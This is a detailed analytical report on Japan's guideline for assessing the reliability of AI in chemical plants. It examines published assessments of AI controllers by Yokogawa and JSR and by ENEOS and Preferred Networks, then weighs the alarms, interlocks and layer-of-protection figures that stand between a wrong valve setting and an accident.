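The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. If the team decided that the interlock left only insignificant damage, the controller would move to the bottom row and get level 0 in both modes. This is reasonable in principle, since a working interlock protects the plant equally well whether the operator or the controller moved the valve. But removing the operator would then have no effect on the level, and safety would depend on the interlock and on the hazard analysis that judged it sufficient, neither of which the guideline assesses.

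Advisory mode can also be hard to classify. The middle column covers AI that makes decisions a person always confirms, and the right-hand column covers AI that only supplies information. If operators compare the AI's proposal with other readings and then choose a setting, the system belongs in the right-hand column. If they enter nearly every proposal unchanged, they are arguably confirming the AI's decisions. That would raise the level for the small repair from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the screen and the written procedure might be identical. A reviewer could examine how often operators reject a proposal, but the guideline classifies systems by their design.

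### What the guideline leaves to HAZOP

The first edition left some confusion about how this procedure related to older hazard reviews. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a short summary of the second edition, lists a clarification of this relationship first among the changes.

The ministries' guideline depends on HAZOP, failure modes and effects analysis and similar methods to identify what could go wrong in the plant, how bad it would be, and whether the existing safeguards would stop it. It uses the results to assess how much the plant is relying on the AI to avoid errors, and whether the developers have done enough to justify that reliance.

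A hazard analysis can affect the risk avoidance level by letting the team skip a new SIL assessment in step 1 and by lowering the severity of the harm in step 2. According to the Liaison Council, the team could skip the assessment if, for example, the HAZOP found no dangerous scenarios, the AI can neither cause a dangerous scenario nor help it spread, or an automatic shutdown is reliable enough. A closed-loop controller on a column of flammable material is unlikely to meet either of the first two conditions, because a wrong valve position could itself cause an accident. Skipping the assessment would most likely depend on the shutdown system.

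A team excused from the SIL assessment must still do one if the table later gives an asterisk. A team can use a hazard analysis to lower the severity only if it can adequately justify the findings.

The ministries list HAZOP, failure modes and effects analysis, and fault tree analysis (which works backwards from an accident to its causes), but do not rank them for this purpose. The choice could matter a great deal, because a team that used only failure modes and effects analysis, which focuses on broken parts, could confirm the plant's safety without considering the error that the guideline is about.

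The assessment team also risks counting the same operator twice. HAZOP participants might judge an accident unlikely to be serious because an operator would respond to the alarm. The team might then use that finding to lower the severity, and also choose a lenient column because the same operator checks the AI's proposals. In layer of protection analysis, Bridges and colleagues' rule against counting a work group twice would forbid this.

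### The example for optimising operation

Section 3.3.5 applies the method to AI that looks for the best operating settings. Its first example is a Yokogawa system for a butadiene plant, trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator. This is almost certainly the Yokkaichi project at an early stage. The caption describes a reference system that makes suggestions, which people can choose whether to use. The detailed example that follows also assumes advisory mode, so it uses the right-hand column of the table.

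The example also assumes that the plant has a reliable external safety mechanism and an independent emergency shutdown system. Under these assumptions, the AI needs no SIL and gets a risk avoidance level between 0 and 0.2. The ministries warn readers not to assume that a similar system will get the same result. There is no companion example for closed-loop control, which JSR began about ten months after the second edition came out.

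One relaxation in the example would be risky to copy in closed-loop control. When the AI has no safety function, developers do not have to keep its dangerous proposals as close to zero as possible, because the external mechanism and the operator's judgement will stop them from reaching the plant. In closed-loop control the operator no longer screens each move, so a team that kept the same tolerance would be relying on the external mechanism to catch every dangerous proposal.

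Other parts of the section suit either mode:

- Developers who generate data with a simulator must fully verify that the simulator is valid, and they should check whether the data include disturbances such as weather.
- The team must test the AI before it goes into operation. This rule is aimed at reinforcement learning, which some developers put into service untested so that it can improve on the job.
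- The plant should keep monitoring the AI's chosen settings and confirm that its raw materials stay within the expected range.
- The team should consider limiting the AI's output, because chasing the best possible result can push a process towards instability.

The section also advises plants to update the model whenever they change the equipment or operating procedures. This advice is in tension with one of the benefits Yokogawa advertised in 2023, that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Under the guideline, a plant shouldn't assume that its controller can tolerate such changes.

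The guideline sets no universal pass mark. The plant owner and the vendor agree on any numerical targets, usually while they are building the AI and can see what it can achieve. The guideline's FAQ advises against a target of "zero errors", since no amount of data can guarantee perfect accuracy, and recommends realistic targets backed by conventional safeguards. This flexibility is sensible for a document that covers everything from pipe corrosion to distillation, but it means a company can follow the procedure without publishing, or perhaps even setting, a limit on how much the liquid level in a column may vary.

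According to the FAQ, a team whose system starts in advisory mode but may later run by itself should set the level for the system it is building now. It is also useful to work out in advance how much the level would rise if people were less involved, and to note this in the remarks column of the form. An assessment for advisory mode therefore doesn't settle the level for closed-loop control. Under the guideline, a team that redesigns the system during the procedure, including the part people play in it, goes back to step 1.

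Under the guideline, adding a second AI to check the first does not count toward reliability, because in 2021 the ministries did not think that several AI components could reliably back one another up. A conventional program can serve as the check if the team has confirmed its reliability.

### Who signs off

Chapter 4 divides a project into 14 steps and suggests who should carry out and review each one. The plant system staff, who look after computers such as the DCS, set the risk avoidance level. The machine-learning developers then set the matching internal quality and build the AI. A quality assurance team tests the complete system and carries out the acceptance inspection, and corporate planners decide whether to put it into use.

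Operators review the system's purpose, its development and the acceptance results. The environment and safety department reviews the protective systems and the test results. When the plant system staff set the risk avoidance level, however, the only listed reviewer is the field manager, who runs production or maintenance. A plant could easily add the safety department, and it would be wise to, because a level set too low weakens the requirements in all the later steps.

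The vendor can play a large part in the assessment. In the guideline's example of a typical project, the AI vendor checks the quality of its own machine-learning component, and the plant system staff may come from the system vendor or the plant owner. The ministries say quality assurance "may need" an appropriate degree of independence from the developers, and refer companies to their existing standards for how much. They do not require an outside assessor, and a reviewer can check the relevant points from experience without reading or understanding the guideline. This makes it easier to involve a busy production manager, but a reviewer who doesn't know the guideline may not notice that the team has chosen the wrong column of the table.

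The FAQ requires the plant owner to take part in assessing the AI, even if a vendor leads the project, because only the owner can judge what an error would do to the plant. The companies may otherwise divide the roles as they like.

After an update to the AI, the project returns to the testing step, where the quality assurance team checks again that the AI meets its required level. The guideline does not call for another period in advisory mode, so a plant could follow it and still replace a controller within weeks, provided the tests were good enough.

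### Advice written with the industry

The guideline has little legal force. The FDMA sent a notice with the second edition to prefectures and city fire chiefs on 30 March 2021, and described the notice as advice under Article 37 of the Fire Organization Act. The FDMA asked prefectures to tell their municipalities about the guideline, but didn't order anyone to use it. The guideline comes closest to having legal force through a 2020 notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act. That notification allows AI in certain inspections and requires companies to consider safety by consulting materials such as this guideline. Companies must still obey the ordinary law on plant hazards, which the guideline doesn't relax or interpret.

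A committee wrote the guideline over about a year. METI's *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業（プラント IT化促進に向けた調査）報告書* (2021), which the consultancy Mitsubishi Research Institute prepared as the committee's secretariat, lists eight closed sessions between April 2020 and March 2021, seven online and one in writing. The secretariat prepared the papers, collected comments and revised the text.

The committee had 20 members, including its chair, Yoshiyuki Yamashita, a professor of chemical engineering. Thirteen worked for companies that run plants, build them or sell technology to them. The other seven came from universities, public research institutes and the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan. The list of members confirms Yokogawa's account that Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of JSR took part. Observers included trade associations, government safety offices and the commerce division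 of Yokkaichi's city government, but no trade union or residents' group.

Kobuchi and Masutani's companies started the butadiene project in August 2020, three months before the first edition came out. The two men were therefore helping to write the guideline while their companies developed a controller that they would assess against it. Yokogawa also tried the guideline on two of its own maintenance systems, and METI reports that feedback from such trials went into the second edition. The ministries published seven completed assessments as models for others to follow. All seven came from projects involving a company that had a seat on the committee or belonged to a corporate group that did.

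There were good reasons to involve plant owners and vendors in writing the guideline. Few others in 2020 knew both how a butadiene column behaves and how a reinforcement-learning controller fails. Plant owners understood the consequences of an accident, and vendors knew which tests were possible. A committee of outsiders might have written requirements that nobody could meet, or missed practical problems such as a model becoming outdated after maintenance. The trials also gave the ministries a chance to fix confusing instructions before more companies relied on them.

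Companies with AI to sell or install might prefer a standard that their own projects could pass. The committee was not completely free to write such a standard, because it took the eight items of internal quality and their requirements unchanged from AIST's guideline. But it adapted both axes of the risk table, which determine how much difference a human operator makes and how much harm counts as serious.

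The final table does not appear to favour vendors of closed-loop controllers. It requires a SIL assessment for any such controller whose errors could cause even minor injury or modest damage, unless the people at risk could easily avoid the harm. The guideline is more lenient in giving credit for independent safeguards and allowing a choice of reviewers. Both provisions have a reasonable engineering or practical justification, and there is no evidence that any company bent a rule in its own favour. But the committee met in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone argued for an independent assessor, or why the safety department has no listed part in setting the level.

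## What do the published assessments of two Japanese controllers contain?

Two of the seven assessments that the ministries published as examples to follow cover AI that chooses a plant's operating settings. Both appear in the Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), which gives each four pages of diagrams and tables. ENEOS assessed a system it was building with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company (example 5-1), and Yokogawa and JSR assessed a reinforcement-learning system for a distillation column (example 5-2).

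Example 5-2 is an assessment of advisory mode, in which an operator decides whether to use the AI's settings. The ministries published it in March 2021, ten months before the Yokkaichi plant gave up that arrangement and let the controller move valves by itself.

The summary condenses a longer document, 信頼性評価実用例実施記録（7例） ("records of seven practical examples of reliability assessment"), which METI's consultants expected the ministries to publish that same month with an English translation. The longer record should contain each system's risk avoidance level and the reasons for it, which the summary omits. In December 2026 the ministries' index page for these documents would not open, and searches did not find the record elsewhere. The gaps described below are in the summary, and the longer record may fill some of them.

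### The Yokogawa and JSR example

Yokogawa and JSR wanted the system to maintain product quality and save energy by adjusting the plant more finely than operators could. Its two functions were to match what operators did by hand, and then to use less energy than they did while maintaining quality. The wording of the functions suggests closed-loop control, since one refers to "AI control" and the other to "automatic operation". In the description below them, however, the AI offers its settings to the operator, who judges from experience whether they are appropriate and decides how to run the plant.

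The AI's inputs are readings from the plant, such as the feed entering the column, temperatures and the amount of product. It was trained on data from a process simulator and tested on one year of readings from the real equipment. A year includes each season only once, which is not much for a column sensitive to the weather. JSR later told METI that it had used two years of past data, so the companies may have extended the test after the summary came out.

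The companies translated their aims for the plant into requirements for the AI:

| Type | Aim for the plant | Requirement for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never take equipment beyond its permitted safe operating specification | Keep the output within a corresponding range |
| Risk avoidance | Stable output under varied conditions | Keep the "prediction accuracy" of the settings above a certain level |
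| Performance | Use less energy than before | Propose settings that keep an energy-efficiency measure above a certain level |

The summary does not give the range or either of the "certain levels". It also lists these requirements as examples, so the project may have had others.

Of the three requirements, the limit on the output is the most useful for safety, but a valve can stay inside its permitted range and still cause trouble. If 100 tonnes of liquid enter a column every hour and the outlet valve lets out only 90, the column gains 10 tonnes an hour and will eventually flood, even if that outlet flow is acceptable for a few minutes. An engineer who sets the range has to consider how long the valve might stay at one end of it, as well as how far it can move, but the summary includes no time limit.

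The accuracy requirement is harder to interpret because there is no obvious correct answer to compare a reinforcement-learning controller's proposed actions with. If the team compared them with operators' actions from the past year, a controller that copied the operators would get the best score, and any improvement on their methods would count as an error. Plant staff later praised the controller for moves that people would never have thought of, which would have lowered its score on such a test. The companies may have had a better measure in mind, but the summary doesn't define one.

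No requirement specifically covers product quality, although it is part of the system's stated purpose, and the example does not mention the liquid level. Both caused problems when operators began trying the controller's proposals. The aim of stable output comes close to covering this, but a requirement that named the level and gave a permitted swing would have given the reviewers something to check before the trial.

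The system diagram has a box for an external safety mechanism, with the text "monitoring with rule-based indicators, monitoring with inspection equipment, etc.", and another for independent safety systems, with the text "interlocks, alarm systems, etc." Both are marked as examples. The same words appear in the diagram for an AI that estimates the thickness of pipe walls, so they are probably template text. Six of the seven diagrams use this wording for the external mechanism. In the seventh, the engineering company JGC Japan replaced it with the name of a real safeguard, its existing corrosion calculation.

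The diagram therefore doesn't show whether the butadiene column had an external safety mechanism in March 2021 or the form only had a space for one. This matters because a suitable mechanism can lower the risk avoidance level.

### Is this the Yokkaichi controller?

The companies do not name the plant, the product or the site in example 5-2, but other documents provide strong evidence that the site is Yokkaichi.

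METI's casebook of subsidised projects includes one by Yokogawa and JSR to build an AI control system for a butadiene plant. As in example 5-2, the method is reinforcement learning on a simulator, followed by a period in which operators treat the AI's values as a reference. According to Yokogawa's case study, its subsidised project with JSR started at the Yokkaichi butadiene facility in August 2020.

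The way the ministries collected their examples is also consistent with example 5-2 describing Yokogawa and JSR's reinforcement-learning project on a distillation column. METI's consultants directly supported three of the seven assessments. Others came from a parallel exercise attached to the subsidy programme, and the companies behind all four remaining examples appear in the programme's casebook. If example 5-2 described something else, Yokogawa and JSR would have needed a second reinforcement-learning project on another distillation column at the same time, and neither company has mentioned one.

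### What changed before the controller ran by itself

Assessing advisory mode first was acceptable, since the guideline allows it and the ministries labelled the example accurately. But treating the assessment as evidence about the controller that went into service is a problem.

According to METI's casebook, closed-loop control was already the project's final aim. If Yokogawa and JSR followed the FAQ's suggestion to note how much the level would rise with less human involvement, the note would be in the longer record.

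Such a note can be short, as another example shows. Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC assessed an AI that sorts photographs of pipes into three grades of corrosion. They were considering a future version in which nobody would check the pipes graded as having no problem. In a footnote to their diagram, they explain that this change would move the system to different categories for human involvement. The diagram for example 5-2 has no such footnote, although the change planned there was larger.

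At least three things were different by January 2022:

- **The operator's check had gone.** Nobody approved each setting before it reached the valves.
- **The model had changed.** JSR revised it during the advisory stage. Even by the longer account of that stage, if it ran up to the switch-over, it began no earlier than July 2021. When the ministries published the assessment, advisory mode itself was still a plan.
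- **The AI needed a working connection to the valves.** In the assessed arrangement, operators passed on the settings through the DCS. According to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, Yokogawa's controller runs on a separate "Control AI Station" and exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a standard way of linking industrial computers. If that link fails in advisory mode, operators lose a suggestion. If it fails in closed loop, the valves lose their controller.

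A new reliability assessment would have dealt with the first two changes, but the plant would have needed to examine the link in a hazard analysis.

Some of the original work would still have been useful, because the simulator, the historical test data and the limit on the output are relevant regardless of who or what moves the valve.

The company and government documents cited so far contain no assessment of the closed-loop version. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company can fill in the form without publishing it. Yokogawa claimed in its 2022 announcement that reinforcement learning "can be safely applied in an actual plant", but it cited the 35-day test as evidence, not an assessment made beforehand.

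### The ENEOS and Preferred Networks example

ENEOS and Preferred Networks assessed the more demanding arrangement from the start, in which the AI's output goes directly to the plant (example 5-1). The diagram for example 5-2 has one box for judging whether a proposed setting is appropriate and another for choosing the actual setting. The ENEOS diagram has neither, and it also has one fewer box marked "final decision". The diagrams differ in the same way in the Liaison Council's Japanese original, *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), so the difference is not a translation error.

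The overview shows interlocks, safety valves and an operator monitoring the plant, both before and after the AI is introduced. It is slightly more specific than the overview for example 5-2, which shows the DCS but no interlocks. The boxes in the ENEOS safety diagram contain the same stock text as those in Yokogawa's.

The system is meant to keep operation steady when the weather or another disturbance upsets the plant, and to find the best combination of output and energy use when conditions are calm. ENEOS wanted it to do at least as well as experienced operators, many of whom were approaching retirement.

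It learns in a different way from the Yokkaichi controller. In supervised learning, a program studies past cases for which the answer is already known. Here the cases are plant records: fluid properties, flows, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels over time. From these the program learns to predict results such as the properties of the product. In simplified form:

predicted later value = f(recent readings, valve settings)

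Here *f* is the relationship the program has learned. A controller can use the prediction to look for valve settings that will keep the later value within its limits. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) includes a graph in which the system predicted that a product property would exceed its upper limit if nobody acted, and made an adjustment that kept the property within range. The announcement does not explain how the system chooses among several workable adjustments.

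Competent operators produced most of the plant records, so the records contain few examples of what happens when someone leaves a valve in a bad position for an hour. The program trained on them may predict poorly in such cases. ENEOS and Preferred Networks supplemented the records with simulated data, which should help if the simulator is accurate in those situations.

The requirements reflect this weakness:

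| Type | Aim for the plant | Requirement for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never operate equipment beyond its design limits | Keep the output within the range of safe operation |
| Risk avoidance | Show whether current conditions are inside or outside the AI's trained range | Limit how often the AI treats unfamiliar conditions as familiar |
| Performance | Give operators fewer alarms to deal with | Bring DCS alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible |
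| Performance | Balance output and energy use in steady conditions | Keep their combined value in money above a certain level |

The second requirement has no counterpart in example 5-2. It amounts to a limit on this fraction:

misjudgement rate = unfamiliar cases that the AI treats as familiar ÷ all unfamiliar cases

If a plant spends 100 hours a year in unfamiliar conditions and the misjudgement rate is 5%, the AI would control the plant for about five of those hours without any warning. The summary gives neither the permitted rate nor a limit on the opposite error, which is treating familiar conditions as unfamiliar. A system that treated all conditions as unfamiliar would have a misjudgement rate of zero but would be useless.

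The rate is also hard to measure. A team needs test cases from outside the trained range, but the summary describes the training and test data in the same words. Perhaps the simulator supplied the unfamiliar cases, or the team held back some unusual periods from the records.

Even a reliable warning protects the plant only if it leads to a suitable response. In advisory mode, an operator who sees the warning can ignore the AI's next proposal. When the AI's output goes straight to the plant, the system needs a defined response, such as holding the valves where they are, returning control to the DCS, or carrying on while an operator decides. Example 5-1 does not include this step, which is surprising for a system that is supposed to act without approval.

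Yokogawa and JSR were much more optimistic about unfamiliar conditions. METI's casebook lists, among their project's innovations, that reinforcement learning can cope with situations outside past experience. This is partly true, because a program that learns on a simulator can try a cold night with little waste heat even if the plant has never had one, and can make mistakes in the simulator that operators would avoid in the plant. But a controller can still meet conditions that its designers never thought to simulate. A warning like the one ENEOS required would have been useful at Yokkaichi too, although engineers would have had to base it on the range of the simulator's training runs rather than historical records.

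The casebook also describes ENEOS's plan to develop its system by repeatedly revising the model and trying it on real equipment, which the company could do because it owned plants. This is a fast way to find problems that a simulator misses, but it also makes an assessment go out of date quickly. The summary doesn't identify which version the companies assessed.

### From two days to continuous operation

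In 2020, ENEOS planned to introduce the AI on the main units of its Kawasaki refinery and then at its other refineries, according to slides from METI and its partner ministries. The first unit extracted butadiene, and the companies first achieved automatic control there in February 2021. The available dates do not show whether they finished their assessment before or after that.

ENEOS (2021) and Preferred Networks announced in December 2021 that the AI had operated the unit for two consecutive days and had also kept it steady when the amount of material passing through it changed. Like the Yokogawa and JSR project, the work had received a METI subsidy for industrial safety.

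Continuous operation began in January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023). A year later the companies extended the method to a crude distillation unit, which separates crude oil into products such as naphtha and diesel. The figures below come from the companies' announcements.

| Unit at Kawasaki | Operation | Main factors monitored | Valves adjusted | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction | Two days, announced December 2021 | 25 | 12 | Not given |
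| Butadiene extraction | Continuous from January 2023 | 13 | 9 | 363 |
| Crude distillation | Continuous from January 2024 | 24 | 13 | 930 |

The second announcement describes a smaller butadiene system than the first, with three fewer valves and about half as many main factors. ENEOS and Preferred Networks haven't explained the difference. They may have found that some valves were better left to conventional control, or they may have counted differently.

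These systems control many more valves than the Yokkaichi controller, which has two, and this makes a hazard review harder. If there are nine valves and any combination of them could be wrong at once, there are 2⁹ − 1, or 511, combinations to consider. With 13 valves there are 8,191. A HAZOP team could not discuss them all, so it would have to group valves that affect the same equipment, or concentrate on interlocks that work no matter which valves are wrong.

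Crude distillation also brings a new kind of disturbance, because refineries regularly switch from one crude oil to another, and the new oil may contain a different mixture of light and heavy substances. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation of Crude Oil* (2024) reports that the AI kept the unit stable during a switch. This is a good test if the AI had never handled the new oil before. The announcement doesn't make clear whether it had, and prior experience would have made the test much easier.

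The companies say both systems are more efficient than manual operation, but their announcements give no percentage or comparison period. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated page on the company's website, describes both as being in regular operation. ENEOS and Preferred Networks plan to sell the technology to other companies.

These announcements present safety mainly as a benefit of depending less on individual operators' skill. Neither Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) nor the 2021 and 2024 announcements mention a hazard review, an output limit or the warning about unfamiliar conditions, so they don't show whether the warning in example 5-1 reached the running plant. The crude distillation unit would also have needed its own reliability assessment.

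ENEOS's example nevertheless has one clear advantage over Yokogawa's, because the companies assessed the mode they went on to use. Example 5-1 therefore shows more about what a Japanese company required of a closed-loop controller before 2022, even though Yokkaichi is the better-known case.

### The two examples beside a HAZOP

The guideline leaves the plant's hazards to HAZOP and similar methods, so it would be unfair to fault the companies for omitting a HAZOP from a reliability assessment. Both plants may have thorough, unpublished HAZOP worksheets. The comparison is still useful because someone who hears that the ministries published a safety assessment of the Yokkaichi controller might reasonably expect it to include an analysis of how the controller could cause an accident.

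A HAZOP team filling in the "level too high" row for the butadiene column, for example, would need to know what could make the controller hold a valve in the wrong position, how soon the column would flood, where the liquid or vapour would go, and which alarm or interlock would act first. Example 5-2 includes none of this information. The most closely related item is a requirement to keep the AI's output within a permitted range.

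| What a HAZOP records | ENEOS and Preferred Networks, example 5-1 | Yokogawa and JSR, example 5-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations, such as "level too high" | Operation beyond design limits; conditions outside the trained range | Operation beyond the safe specification; unstable output |
| Causes | Weather and air temperature as general disturbances; no specific faults | Unspecified disturbances; no specific faults |
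| Consequences if nothing intervenes | None for a wrong setting; fires and leaks at Japanese plants mentioned as background | None |
| Safeguards | Output limit, warning of unfamiliar conditions, interlocks, safety valves and operator monitoring; no trip points | Output limit and the operator's decision on each proposal; interlocks and alarms only as stock examples |
| Actions, with a person responsible for each | None | None |

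## Which safeguards stood between the AI and an accident?

Four kinds of safeguard stood between a wrong valve setting at Yokkaichi and an accident, roughly in this order: rule-based limits on the command, an alarm in the DCS once the column began to drift, an interlock if nobody corrected the drift, and the plant's safety instrumentation. Yokogawa and the plant's owner have mentioned all four, but in separate accounts over several years. Their written accounts don't give the value at which any safeguard acts or the sensor it uses.

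### Output limits

The only source for the output limits is Control Global's sponsored article, which doesn't say what they restricted. They might have limited a valve's opening, how far it could move in one step, or both. Limits on the opening would stop a software fault from slamming a valve shut. A limit on each step would slow a large, sudden swing and give the staff time to react. But a series of reasonable-looking moves in the wrong direction could stay within both limits.

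Having two valves makes this harder. The Yokkaichi controller sets two valves that supply heat to the reboiler, one for waste heat and one for steam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tonnes of liquid reach the bottom of the column every hour and 20 tonnes leave as product, so the reboiler has to boil off the remaining 80. Within the output limits, the waste heat can boil off between 30 and 60 tonnes an hour, and the steam between 20 and 50.

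| Boiled off by waste heat | Boiled off by steam | Total | Liquid at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 80 | Steady |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | Steady |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | Gains 30 tonnes an hour |
| 60 | 50 | 110 | Loses 30 tonnes an hour |

Every command in the table is within its limit. Narrowing the ranges wouldn't solve the problem, because the column needs the low waste-heat setting when waste heat is scarce and the low steam setting when it is plentiful. If the bottom has room for another 15 tonnes before liquid reaches the lowest tray, the settings in the third row would use it up in half an hour. (In a real column, weaker boiling would eventually send less liquid back down, which would slow the rise.)

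Engineers could limit the total instead. If it had to stay between 75 and 85 tonnes an hour, the amount of liquid could rise by at most 5 tonnes an hour, and the operators would have three hours. But the right total depends on how much liquid is arriving, so this limit needs a flow measurement. If the controller uses the same measurement, one bad reading could cause errors in both the controller and the limit.

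ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. In its chapter on safeguards, ISO/IEC (2024) warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI only imitates the limiter. It also considers limits based only on the current input poorly suited to equipment that responds slowly. A column responds slowly, so it may already be moving toward an unsafe state by the time its level looks wrong.

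The alternative it describes is a barrier function. Engineers work out which conditions a conventional backup controller could still recover from, and they switch to the backup before the AI leaves that region. In the invented column, suppose the backup needs 10 minutes to stop a rise. At 30 tonnes an hour, another 5 tonnes would collect in that time, so the condition for leaving the AI in charge is:

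tonnes gained so far + 30 × (10 ÷ 60) ≤ 15

The switch has to happen once the bottom has gained 10 tonnes, although it has room for 15.

This method needs a backup that can steady the column, but at Yokkaichi the companies chose a column that PID and advanced process control had failed to handle. The backup doesn't have to be good at saving energy, so an ordinary loop that kept the level safe by using plenty of steam might be enough. The companies have not said whether such a loop exists or whether the operators would have to go back to adjusting the valves by hand.

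An output limit also has to keep working when the AI fails. If engineers program the limit on the AI's separate computer, a crash or a botched model update could disable both. A limit programmed in the plant's distributed control system applies to any command that arrives. The companies haven't disclosed where they programmed theirs.

### Alarms

The DCS alarms stayed active and guard against drift that the output limits let through, provided that an operator responds in time. *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022) quotes Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi as saying that people are "still very important" for recovering from unexpected disturbances.

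Running the AI on its own computer helps because the DCS can still sound the alarm if the AI makes a bad decision. Sharing a level transmitter between the AI and the alarm would undo much of that benefit. If the transmitter read too low, the AI would let liquid build up and the alarm would stay silent.

Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written by a Yokogawa vice president, describes a step in which the plant's technical team confirms that the model "correctly interfaces" with the related safety and alarm systems. The test is sensible and could catch a lost signal or an alarm that no longer reaches the control room, but correctly connected systems can still depend on the same faulty instrument.

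### Interlocks and safety instrumentation

Yokogawa's 2022 announcement credits safety in the trial to "existing interlocks and other safety functions", and another Yokogawa vice president repeated this in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*. One advantage of existing interlocks is that they are unlikely to depend on the AI, because engineers designed them before it arrived. But those engineers were planning for a column run by people, who make different mistakes. Safeguards were probably added for the trial, since Kanokogi says in Tate's piece in *Dialogue* that people helped "design the safety layers" beforehand. That may refer to the output limits.

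The type of interlock on the column also matters. A footnote in the announcement seems to define the word as a mechanism that prevents startup until certain conditions are met. An interlock like that could stop someone from starting a pump against a closed valve, but it wouldn't protect a column that is already running. Protecting against a bad setting requires a trip, such as one that stops the feed when the level is too high or cuts the heat when the level is too low. The companies haven't said which trips this column has.

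The interlocks could run in the DCS, in separate equipment, or in both. Yokogawa says its DCS includes "various interlocking functions" and works alongside emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the plant "is equipped with safety instrumentation", which suggests separate equipment, though it may not monitor the level in this column. Fire protection would help only after a release.

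IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) requires plants to keep these systems separate enough from ordinary control that a control fault can't compromise them. A plant may not use one device for both control and safety if the device's failure would upset the process in a way that requires the safety system to act, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The plant must also look for common causes of failure, such as dirt that plugs several sensors at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends different technologies, independent utilities and physical separation.

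Two safeguards can fail together if they depend on the same part, as happened before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Brazier (2025) reports in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control* that a faulty level switch disabled both an alarm and the automatic pipeline shutdown, and the tank overflowed with petrol.

### Was the AI ever the only barrier?

Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told the 2026 conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Taken literally, this is easy to believe, because the companies have described the interlocks consistently since 2022 and the plant was handling butadiene long before it had an AI. But a barrier protects the plant only from the particular failures it works against.

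| What goes wrong | Output limits | DCS alarm | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller picks a bad pair of settings | May let both through | Works | Works |
| Controller's level transmitter reads low | Let ordinary-looking commands through | Silent if it uses that transmitter | Fails if it uses that transmitter |
| Controller's computer or link stops | No help, since no command arrives | Works once the level drifts | Works |
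| Steam valve sticks open | No help, since commands no longer move it | Works, if the operator can cut the heat another way | Fails if it relies on that valve |

If the alarm and the interlock both used the controller's level transmitter, a false reading would leave the plant relying on its relief valves and on someone noticing that other readings contradicted it. The companies have not ruled out this arrangement, but it is unlikely, because a plant that handles butadiene under pressure would normally have some shutdown equipment with its own sensors. Sakura's statement is therefore probably true even on the stricter interpretation, but outsiders cannot verify it.

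### An illustrative layer of protection calculation

Neither company has published a layer of protection analysis for the column, so this example uses round numbers for illustration. Suppose the column's control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, the response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and a high-level interlock fails 1 time in 100. An analyst would multiply these figures to estimate how often the column would flood.

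| Arrangement | Calculation | Floods a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and interlock are independent of the controller and each other | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm uses the controller's level sensor and gets no credit | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Interlock runs in the DCS, so only it or the alarm counts | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |

Sharing one sensor changes the estimate from one flood in 10,000 years to one in 1,000, even though the plant has the same list of safeguards. Giving the alarm no credit is deliberately harsh, because it would still work whenever the sensor did. If a faulty sensor caused one in five of the control failures, the true figure would be lower:

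(0.02 × 1 × 0.01) + (0.08 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00028 floods a year

The third row follows from limits in IEC 61511. The standard lets a plant claim less than a tenfold reduction in risk for a safeguard in an ordinary control system, so an interlock that fails only 1 time in 100 has to be part of a safety instrumented system. Kenexis, an American safety consultancy, also describes a limit of two items from the ordinary control system in any one scenario. The control failure that starts the accident counts as one, so the assessment can include the DCS alarm or the DCS interlock, but not both. A standby DCS processor doesn't count as another layer.

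The starting figure of 0.1 reflects another limit. IEC does not let a team assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, unless engineers have built it to the safety standard. That is about once in 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year, according to Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis. He considers the figure pessimistic, since at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten such failures a year. He still accepts it, partly because plants often change their control loops without a formal review, which leaves more room for human error.

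But 0.1 is the lowest dangerous failure rate that a team is allowed to assume for ordinary control, and a learned controller might fail more often. If it failed dangerously once a year, every result in the table would be ten times higher. The calculation also gives the output limits no credit, because their values are unknown and they may not stop a bad pair of settings.

### What failure-free running proves

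A plant could try to estimate the starting figure from the controller's own record. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a period T is:

e^(−λT)

Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound used earlier, about 3 ÷ T, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table compares the resulting bounds with the IEC's figure of 0.00001 an hour, or about 0.088 a year.

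| Running time without a dangerous failure | Upper 95% bound, failures a year | Compared with IEC's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | About 31 | 360 times as high |
| One year | 3 | 34 times as high |
| Four years | 0.75 | 9 times as high |
| 34 years | 0.088 | Equal |

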